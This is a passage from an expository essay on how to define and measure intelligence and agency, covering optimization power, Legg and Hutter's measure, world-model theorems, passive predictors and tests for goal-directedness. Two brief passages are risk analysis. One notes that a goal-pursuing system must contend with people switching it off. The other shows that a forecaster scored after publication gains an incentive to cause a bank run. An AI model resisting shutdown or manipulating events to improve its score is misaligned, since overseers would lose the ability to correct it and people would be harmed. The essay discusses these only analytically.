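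He calls the result efficient cross-domain optimization. "Cross-domain" excludes narrow experts such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

The division deals with the gift, but it creates other problems. Money, time, electricity and staff have no common unit. Even with a single resource, bits don't grow in proportion to effort. A system that tries 1,000 random designs and keeps the best typically finds one in about the top thousandth, worth 10 bits. With a million tries it gets about 20 bits. Its score drops from 0.01 bits per try to 0.00002, so the same method looks 500 times less intelligent because it ran for longer. It would be fairer to give two systems the same budget and compare the outcomes.

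Legg and Hutter reject including resource limits in the definition of intelligence as "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, there is no need to mention the limits. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computing power. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Dividing ability by brain size would make the rat hundreds of times more intelligent than the person, but nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. A participant in the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* adds that the outcome already reflects the use of resources such as memory and processor time, because a system that spends all its time calculating gets little done.

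Another way to handle the gift comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, whom Legg and Hutter quote as defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". On this view, money and muscles contribute to success but don't count as intelligence. This matches ordinary usage better than the division does, though it doesn't explain how to separate the computational part from the rest in practice.

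A measure of danger doesn't need to divide results by the resources used. Suppose two groups can each build a bomb capable of destroying a city, one for a million dollars and the other for a billion. The first group is a thousand times more efficient, but the people in the city have as much to fear from the second. The danger to them depends on the total a system can achieve, including with whatever resources and access it has, which are the difference between capability and power. Dividing could even hide a danger. If a system starts with a thousand dollars and trades its way to ten billion, counting the ten billion as "resources used" would lower its score because it succeeded.

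Efficiency helps predict how a danger will change. If a system has achieved a lot with few resources, there is reason to worry about what it would do with many more. That is a good reason to record efficiency alongside the total results, but not to replace the total with a ratio of results to resources.

### Success by luck

An agent can also get results by accident. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will have settled on yes. But the players don't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

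Υ allows for this in two ways. First, V is an expected reward, so it averages over chance events within an environment. Second, the weights give higher scores to players who make reasonable guesses about which environment they are in. A game in which answering yes is always rewarded has a shorter description than one with a fatal exception in round thirteen. If the exception takes six extra bits to describe, the ordinary game has 64 times the weight, so the sensible player scores much higher overall. Russell's phrase "can be expected to" serves the same purpose.

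Optimization power has no such protection against luck, because it scores a single outcome. Suppose 1,024 investors guess at random whether the stock market will rise or fall on each of ten days, with even odds each day. On average, one of them will be right every time and score 10 bits. Ten more days would probably expose her luck, because she has only one chance in 1,024 of doing it again. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a modest score can also be evidence against skill. If any skilled system would have achieved at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits suggests that no skilled system was at work.

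Repeated trials usually separate skill from luck, but some successes happen only once. Nobody can rerun a war with the same generals to find out whether the winner was skilled or lucky. A disaster that an agent causes by luck is just as bad as one it causes by skill, but only skill gives much reason to expect the agent to cause another.

### A name for whatever succeeds

If intelligence means the ability to succeed, saying that a system succeeded because it was intelligent seems empty. *The Futility of Intelligence* suggests testing such explanations by replacing the word with "magic". For example, someone might claim that an AI system will use its superior intelligence to become vastly superhuman within weeks. If the claim explains just as much with "magic" in place of "intelligence", then "intelligence" was not explaining anything.

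In his 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion", the economist Robin Hanson imagines people who hope to discover a general theory of betterness and use it to make everything better, including their own ability to make things better, which would set off an explosion of improvement. This sounds silly because a better bicycle and a better marriage have little in common except that people prefer them. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is similar, a label for many separate mental skills with no grand theory behind them. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment.

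Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* replies to this kind of objection by arguing that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting free weights, using a weight machine and so on. These results need not come from a separate thing called Strength. The word is still informative, because a person who has seen the two of them lift free weights can predict who will do better on the weight machine.

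The reply works wherever success at some tasks predicts success at others, as it does in people. Legg and Hutter report that the standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, and that scores predict academic performance well. In machines the correlation varies, and Deep Blue's skill at chess did not predict its ability at anything else. This suggests that "It won the negotiation because it is intelligent" is informative if the evidence of intelligence came from chess, coding and diplomacy exams, but empty if it came from winning that negotiation.

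But Hanson could accept all this and still doubt that anyone can improve the whole bundle at once. Rich countries tend to have good roads, hospitals and schools, but no single invention would improve all three. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he finds implausible, which begins with a small team finding one big innovation in the architecture of its AI system. In a podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discuss his comparison with firms, which he regards as existing superintelligences that improve only slowly. Firms do score well under the effectiveness definition, since a large one can get results in many countries and industries. The reply on Astral Codex Ten is that thinking of intelligence as one thing has so far been the most fruitful approach to AI, and that people who think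 about it differently build worse systems.

Hanson's criticism therefore weakens predictions of sudden improvement more than it weakens the definition. Someone can use "intelligence" as a summary of results across many tasks without assuming that the results have a single cause.

### From games to the world

McCarthy's definition mentions goals "in the world", but the formula for Υ does not distinguish the world from a game. Legg and Hutter allow an environment to be as narrow as noughts and crosses. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, note that Goertzel's "complex goals in complex environments" has a practical, real-world emphasis that Hutter's all-encompassing design somewhat loses.

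Υ's weights make success on Earth count for almost nothing. Suppose the shortest program that simulates the Earth is 1,000 bits long, which is surely far too short. Then everything a system could achieve here would add at most 2^−1,000 to its score, a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. A system that could run every government on Earth but do nothing in any other environment would score lower than the simple program that records which actions brought reward. A low Υ is therefore no evidence that a system is harmless, though a very high Υ would still be alarming, because an agent that learns so well almost everywhere would probably learn to cope here too.

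*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI starts out knowing nothing about Earth, so some agents that begin with a good deal of knowledge about it do better here. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better than Google's self-driving system at tasks unrelated to driving.

Real opponents can also act outside the rules. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the chess program Stockfish as steering chessboards better than any person can, whatever the opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". That exception hardly matters in a chess tournament, but a system that pursues a goal against people's wishes has to deal with the possibility that they will turn it off. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals may take shape only as they interact. This is too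 strong, because a computable opponent can be part of a computable environment. But they are right that the framework takes the agent, its goal and the boundary between it and its surroundings as given. The rules of a game supply all three, whereas in the world people negotiate, change their minds and join forces, and no referee hands out rewards.

Some mistakes in the world are permanent, so a learner can't explore freely without risking one, whereas a program learning a video game can lose a million times and start again. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that, unlike AIXI, explores enough to approach the best available performance in every computable environment. It does this only by taking actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap it can't escape and then doing as well as possible there. A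 good record in simulations is therefore stronger evidence of effectiveness in the world if the system achieved it with few attempts and no chance to start again.

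## Whether getting results requires true beliefs, and the reverse

An agent that gets results in few attempts, with no chance to start again, presumably knows something about its surroundings. If this always holds, any system that scores high under the effectiveness definition also scores fairly high under the inference definition. The reverse question is whether a system can know a great deal without being able to act on any of it.

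### Consistent choices

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

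The theorem gives the conditions under which numbers like these account for all her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
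- Independence: mixing the same third option into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not reverse her preference between them.

If her preferences meet these conditions, she chooses as though she were maximizing expected utility. Breaking them can cost her money. For example, someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff would pay a little for each swap and end up with her original holiday and less money.

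Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives only utilities, because the probabilities in its lotteries are given. *If Anyone Builds It* credits the theorem with showing that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which is closer to a later result by the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954, Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on how the world turns out, such as going for a stroll without an umbrella. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over a rich enough set of acts satisfy his axioms, only one set of probabilities fits those preferences.

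But those probabilities may be badly wrong. A gambler who is sure that a fair die lands on six half the time can satisfy every axiom and still keep losing money.

A person's choices don't settle what he believes or wants. Suppose a man is indifferent between winning $10 if it rains and winning $10 if it stays dry. He may think that rain is 50% likely. Or he may think that it is 80% likely but value money four times as much on dry days, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Savage gets a single answer by assuming that an outcome is equally desirable whatever the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but favours treating them as such because this best explains the agent's preferences. That seems reasonable for people, who have beliefs and desires anyway,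 but much less convincing for a giant lookup table in which a programmer has stored a consistent set of choices.

An agent can also be effective without being fully consistent. Many people would take $2,400 for certain over a draw from 100 tickets of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Now suppose those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people then prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400. This switch, a kind of example the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, violates independence because the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice. But it is not a good reason to conclude that these people are bad at getting what they want.

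### What success at long tasks reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that an agent is competent and ask what it must know. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term "world model" for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state of the environment leads to each possible next state. With all these probabilities, one could simulate the environment.

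Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that its transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often.

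Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 80% and the agent performs perfectly up to a depth of 201, the estimate of P is within 4 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the estimate is within 5.7 points. But at a depth of 20,001, an agent with that same relative success rate still gives an estimate within 0.6 points. An agent can therefore fail often at long tasks and still contain very accurate information.

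### The sticky door

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 80% of pushes. The robot can press a green button or a red button, and then push the door 100 times. It achieves its goal if it pressed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the only decision that matters is which button to press.

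| k | Chance of success with green ("at most k") | Chance of success with red ("more than k") |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1% | 99% |
| 78 | 35% | 65% |
| 79 | 44% | 56% |
| 80 | 54% | 46% |
| 81 | 64% | 36% |
| 90 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The best robot presses red for every k up to 79 and green from 80 onwards. An observer who sees it switch there can infer that the door opens about 79.4% to 80.4% of the time it is pushed, without watching anyone push it. A robot that acted as if the door opened 60% of the time would press green at k = 70 and succeed 1% of the time, when it could have succeeded 99% of the time by pressing red.

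A mediocre robot that has to succeed only half as often as the best robot can press the wrong button when k is between 78 and 81, because the two chances are close there. For any other k, pressing the wrong button would make it succeed too rarely. The observer's estimate is therefore slightly less precise. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state produces a complete world model.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. At every depth tested, the agents failed as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*,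 Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent can't do without knowledge of its environment by acting randomly. As long as the agent succeeds more than half as often as the best one, its probabilities of choosing each action still reveal the environment, though less precisely. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can observe only part of their surroundings. In computer science, by contrast, randomness can sometimes replace understanding. For example, a randomized test can check whether a number is prime using well-known facts about arithmetic, while an efficient test without randomness relies on deeper mathematics.

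### What a successful agent can ignore

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are exempt from this requirement. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has to achieve every goal straight after its first action, even perfect performance puts no limits on what the individual probabilities could be. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. If one door opens on 80% of pushes and another on 60%, it should push the first, and the same is true if the figures are 8% and 6%. A thermostat similarly works in both draughty and well-insulated houses without any information about how fast they warm up.

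This exemption helps explain why an older result is weak. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control systems, claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a good regulator always does the same thing in the same state. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would also meet this condition, though it would hardly be a model of the system.

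An agent with a single long-term goal needs more information than that, but not a complete model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much one can learn about an environment from the best policy for a single reward. The amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and five actions. A full description of that environment would require 1,900 separate probabilities.

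Agents can also remain ignorant of rare events. Suppose pushing the door sets off an alarm once in 10,000 pushes. For a perfect agent at a depth of 201, the theorem limits the error to 0.1 percentage points, ten times the true probability. So a robot could pass every test of this kind while being badly wrong about the alarm. The theorem therefore offers the least reassurance about rare events, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

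An agent can also succeed without knowing what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. A robot may know that pushing works 80% of the time and pulling 60%, but not whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on these goals leaves such questions open. More generally, Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

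Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent could be as competent as the original theorem requires. They consider agents that choose actions from the current state and goal alone. For any minimum standard, an imperfect agent of this kind will fall below it on some sufficiently deep goal, because small flaws accumulate. For example, an agent that performs one step 99% as well as possible, and has to repeat it 500 times, succeeds less than 1% as often as the best agent.

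Lu and colleagues examine one action and one result at a time. When an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular probability, they can certify that its behaviour implies an accurate estimate of that probability. In their experiments, the bound on the error at a depth of 100 was about 0.67%, compared with about 5.31% under the earlier method. They then gave agents two tasks in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at places where the agents had passed the test, the agents consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at places where the agents had failed it, the agents wandered and often got stuck in loops.

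But the test requires the true probability, or a good independent estimate of it. An examiner can therefore use it to confirm that an agent is right about something the examiner already knows, but not to discover what an agent knows about an unfamiliar subject. If a robot keeps giving up on a door, an observer who knows nothing about the door can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is a bad robot or a good one in a building where the door hardly ever opens.

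### Information and inference

All these theorems concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues emphasize that they haven't shown that an agent uses its world model to plan, or what it "knows" in any deeper sense. Their paper was first titled *General agents need world models*, and "contain", which later replaced "need", fits the proof better. A lookup table that listed the right button for every k would contain the probability that the door opens, in the sense that an observer could work it out from the entries, even if nothing in the table looked like a belief about doors.

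Richens and colleagues often describe the world model as something the agent has learned, but the theorem would apply equally to an agent whose designer had built in every probability. Built-in probabilities alone wouldn't satisfy the inference definition. To count as intelligent under that definition, a robot with a correct map of one building would also have to be able to map other buildings.

The effectiveness definition closes some of this gap by requiring success in many environments. An earlier paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) is more relevant here because it concerns agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings. Suppose the light and the fan in a house always come on together. A robot that works only in this house doesn't need to know whether the light switches on the fan or the fan switches on the light, but it does need to know if someone might disconnect one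 of them. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can cope with a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. No designer could build in the facts about every environment an agent might meet, so an agent that does well in very many unfamiliar environments has to infer the facts about them when it gets there.

### Useful falsehoods

The philosopher Stephen Stich asked in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) why anyone should care whether their beliefs are true. He imagined a man who is right about when his flight leaves, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If the man had been wrong about the time, he would have missed the flight and lived. A true belief can therefore be fatal on one occasion, but someone who regularly got departure times wrong would miss many flights that landed safely.

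Some false beliefs are useful more regularly. Suppose 1% of the rustles in the grass are snakes, running away uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and a bite is as bad as losing 1,000. The animal should run, because staying loses it the equivalent of 10 units on average. An animal that takes every rustle for a snake will do well despite being wrong 99% of the time. But an animal that assigned a 1% probability to a snake, and knew how bad a bite was, would run away as well. The false belief helps only an animal that can't weigh probabilities against harms. An agent that can should put its caution in its utilities, and can keep its probabilities accurate.

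Stich also had a deeper worry, which is that a belief is presumably a brain state, and is true only relative to some way of matching brain states with states of the world. Many matchings are possible, and the usual one isn't obviously the most useful. The sticky door example partly avoids this problem, because an observer can work out the relevant probability from the robot's choices without interpreting its internal states. A robot that keeps winning the bets has to behave in a way that matches how often the door opens, whatever those states mean.

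The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a related argument about perception, which he sums up as "fitness beats truth". He and his colleagues simulated evolution with some creatures that perceived the true amount of a resource and others that perceived only how much it would benefit them. The second kind tended to drive the first to extinction.

In a simple example, animals visit sites with different amounts of water, and sites with too little or too much are bad for drinking. Each animal can perceive only two signals.

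| Amount of water | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for drinking | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Signal in the accurate animal | low | low | low | low | high | high | high | high |
| Signal in the fitness-tuned animal | bad | bad | good | good | good | good | bad | bad |
| Value for nesting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each animal chooses between two random sites. The accurate animal's signals don't help it choose where to drink, because "low" and "high" sites are both worth 4.5 on average. The fitness-tuned animal picks a "good" site, worth 8 on average, whenever there is one, so it averages 6.25.

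But the result reverses if the animals also need somewhere dry to nest. The accurate animal chooses a "low" site whenever it can and gets 7.5 on average, while the fitness-tuned animal's signals don't help it choose, so it gets 5. If both tasks are equally common, the accurate animal averages 6 overall and the fitness-tuned animal about 5.6.

Marlene Berke and colleagues made this reply in 2022, using evolutionary simulations. When creatures had to pursue many different goals with one fixed perceptual system, selection favoured accurate perception. Facts about the world can serve purposes that nobody has thought of yet, while a signal designed for one purpose is often useless for another. The reply doesn't show that Hoffman's simulations were wrong, and it applies much better to people than to animals such as ticks. It is consistent with the world-model theorems, in which the pressure towards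 accuracy also comes from having many goals.

Even the fitness-tuned animal tracks a narrow fact about the world, since its "good" signal reliably indicates that a site is good for drinking. So it would be better to say that a system with few goals can do very well with few truths than that it does well with falsehoods.

### Predictors that never act

The reverse question is whether a system could be extremely good at prediction without steering anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that predicting the physical world sometimes requires developing a theory and testing it, which means designing an experiment, building the equipment, and changing the plan if the experiment turns out to need stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering, because some lines of thought are more productive than others.

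*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, objects that this shows only that passive systems can't make certain predictions. It argues that a weather model that can't run experiments will be less accurate than one that can, but neither can control the weather. Similarly, it says, Google Maps predicts how long a commute will take but can't drive the car. The review also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building danger into their definition.

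This seems right about the concepts. But a purely passive system gets wrong many of the predictions that matter most to anyone who wants to act. Suppose a forecaster sees hospital records that show which patients received a drug and which died, but not how ill they were. Doctors mostly give the drug to severe cases.

| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 36 of 90 died | 6 of 10 died |
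| Mild cases | 1 of 10 died | 18 of 90 died |
| All patients | 37 of 100 died | 24 of 100 died |

The forecaster will learn to predict a 37% chance of death for patients on the drug and 24% for the others. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way. But someone who used them to choose treatments would stop giving the drug, and 40% of patients would then die, compared with 25% if every patient received it. Zhu draws the relevant distinction between models that learn regularities from passive observation and models that predict how an environment responds to actions.

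Someone has to intervene to separate these possibilities cleanly, for example by giving the drug to randomly chosen patients, but it doesn't have to be the forecaster. A passive system could correct its predictions by reading a report of the trial. So strong prediction may depend on a lot of steering, but people can do much of it and pass on the results. They would probably be slower than a machine that ran its own experiments, and might not think of the most informative ones.

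Choosing what to think about is harder to delegate, but it is a limited kind of steering. A system that looks for the most productive line of reasoning is changing its own calculations, not the outside world. Its steering stays limited in this way only if its outputs can't help it reach its internal aim, and forecasts can change the events they predict.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 99% forecast earns a better average logarithmic score (−0.08) than the 10% forecast (−0.47). A system trained to maximize its score after publication would therefore have an incentive to cause a bank run. Its developers could remove the incentive by scoring it only on events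 that its forecasts can't affect, such as past ones.

The reviewer's main example of a passive predictor is the large language model, which predicts the next element in a sequence and, according to the review, cannot act in the world. That description fits the first stage of training better than the systems people now use. Zhu explains that developers follow next-word prediction with further training, including reinforcement learning, and that the resulting systems can use tools and solve problems interactively.

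### Scientist AI

Whether a system can predict well without steering events matters in practice for the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building in 2025. It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for data, and another would use these theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to pursue the idea. Richens and colleagues describe proposals of this kind as passive oracles that are "essentially world models".

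Bengio and colleagues want such a system to help with research and to check the actions of other AI systems by estimating how likely those actions are to cause harm. The second use requires predicting what would happen if an agent did something, so the system can't be merely passive like the hospital forecaster. It needs information about the effects of actions, which it could get from experiments that other people had run.

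An accurate world model could also be useful to someone who wanted an agent. A simple program can list possible plans, use the model to predict the result of each, and carry out the plan with the best predicted result. Richens and colleagues point out that a world model can in principle support good plans for any well-defined goal. In practice, a system with five possible actions at each step has about 95 trillion possible 20-step plans, so the program would also need a good way to decide which to consider. But chess engines have shown that programs can be very good at this kind of search in at least one domain.

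So a Scientist AI seems possible in principle, and the argument from experiments doesn't rule it out. Whether it stayed passive would depend on how its developers trained it and what they connected it to. The theorem about the sticky door allows an observer to extract a world model from a competent agent, but it doesn't imply that everything with a world model is an agent.

### How far the definitions overlap

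The two definitions agree most closely on the most general agents. A system that achieved many long-term goals in many unfamiliar environments would need accurate information about the effects of its actions, and would have to get most of it from evidence. It could still be ignorant of anything that didn't affect its goals. A system that ran companies very well might know little about the history of galaxies, and an examiner who asked about galaxies would underestimate it.

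In simple systems, results are poor evidence of knowledge, because a thermostat, a virus or an agent with one fixed routine can get its result with very little information and no inference.

A forecaster that never acts may be close to being effective or far from it, depending on what it has learned. If it has learned only what tends to happen when nobody interferes, as the hospital forecaster has, connecting it to the world would produce a confident but incompetent agent. A forecaster that can accurately predict the effects of actions may need little more than an internet connection and a program that searches through possible actions.

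## When a system counts as an agent

A program that searches for the best action needs a standard for "best". The effectiveness definition needs one too, because a result is a success only relative to a goal. A landslide that stops across a road would be a success if its goal were to block the road, but a failure if its goal were to reach the river. Nobody thinks it had either goal, but anyone who uses the definition has to be able to explain why it didn't.

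Some goal always fits what a system did, so finding one isn't enough to make the system an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have that as its goal, and that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. It also cites an older mathematical result that a system that values every outcome equally has no reason to prefer one action to another, so this "goal" is consistent with any behaviour. At the other extreme, an observer can choose a goal so specific that only the actual outcome satisfies it. A pebble that could have landed in any of a million places on a beach has about 20 bits of optimization power if its goal was to land exactly where it did.

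### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that an observer may attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so improves predictions. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses knowledge of what the thing is for, and the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Someone who overhears a neighbour on the phone asking her husband to buy wine on his way home can predict that a man will soon arrive with a bottle. A physicist would need to know the positions of an enormous number of particles to make the same prediction.

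Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) summarises the rule that any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. The word "usefully" excludes cases such as a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. Dennett dismissed that idea because it predicts nothing that people didn't already expect of lecterns. Thermostats are a less clear case, and *Dennett's Ark*, the London Review of Books' review of his book *The Intentional Stance*, notes that he sometimes applied this approach to them.

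Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that beliefs and desires can be real even if they are only aids to prediction. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict at once that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, provided nothing gets in its way, even though gliders aren't part of the rule. Dennett also held that centres of gravity are real because they are good abstract objects. A chair's centre of gravity isn't a piece that can be cut out, but we need to take it into account to predict when the chair will tip over.

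Accounts differ on how real this makes agency. On the reading in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the stance models its behaviour for a given observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and treats the usefulness of attributing agency as good evidence that a system really is an intentional agent. Both views need a way to measure how useful the attribution is. Stich raised the difficulty that people are often irrational, so any such measure that assumed perfect rationality would misdescribe the clearest examples of agents.

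### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent hypothesis names a goal, works out the best action for that goal in each situation, and predicts that the system will usually take it. The observer gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal chances at the start, watches the system, and then applies Bayes' rule:

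probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D).

A is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react to the square in front of it and its own last move, which allows more than 100 trillion rules. An agent could aim to reach any one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the logarithms they report.

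| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | More than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

A triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than a perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was harder to reach and a triangle following a simple rule was less likely to get there. A triangle that set off for one balloon and then turned towards another looked more like a device than an agent until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals.

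A system can pass this test without planning. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves only reacts to the board, but saying "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would take a huge list of numbers. The same is true of a giant lookup table of good moves.

### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. It uses the example of a rock in a pipe to show that watching what a system actually does isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rock that happens to fit the pipe exactly will stop the water as well as any valve could, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider.

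The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can test the mouse as follows.

1. Let the mouse learn the layout. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.
2. Change the layout so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and let the mouse learn this. Going right now works only 30% of the time. If the mouse switches to the left, its choice depends on where the cheese is.
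3. Put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If its choice no longer depends on the cheese, it had been choosing for the sake of the effect.
4. Let the mouse move again, but give it cheese or withhold it regardless of where it ends up. If it stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, under certain assumptions. One is that agents always find the best response to a change. Another is that the experimenter can make every change needed and tell the agents about each one, which is much easier in a simulation than in a real company.

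They also criticise the comparison of agents and devices. It can mistake the rock for an agent, because it is based only on what the system actually does. And it has trouble with very simple systems, whose behaviour already has such a short description that attributing a goal to them could not shorten it.

### How much better than chance

Kenton's test gives a yes or a no, because the mouse either adapts or it doesn't. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score instead in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. They work out how a mouse seeking cheese would behave at each possible success rate, assuming its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. They then take the rate that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour, which is 80%, and compare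 that prediction with a blind guess.

The calculation is the same as for the rain forecasts. Predicting 80% scores an average of −0.72 bits and guessing 50% scores −1, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score zero. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are 0.19 instead of 0.28 and 0.69 instead of 1.) A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

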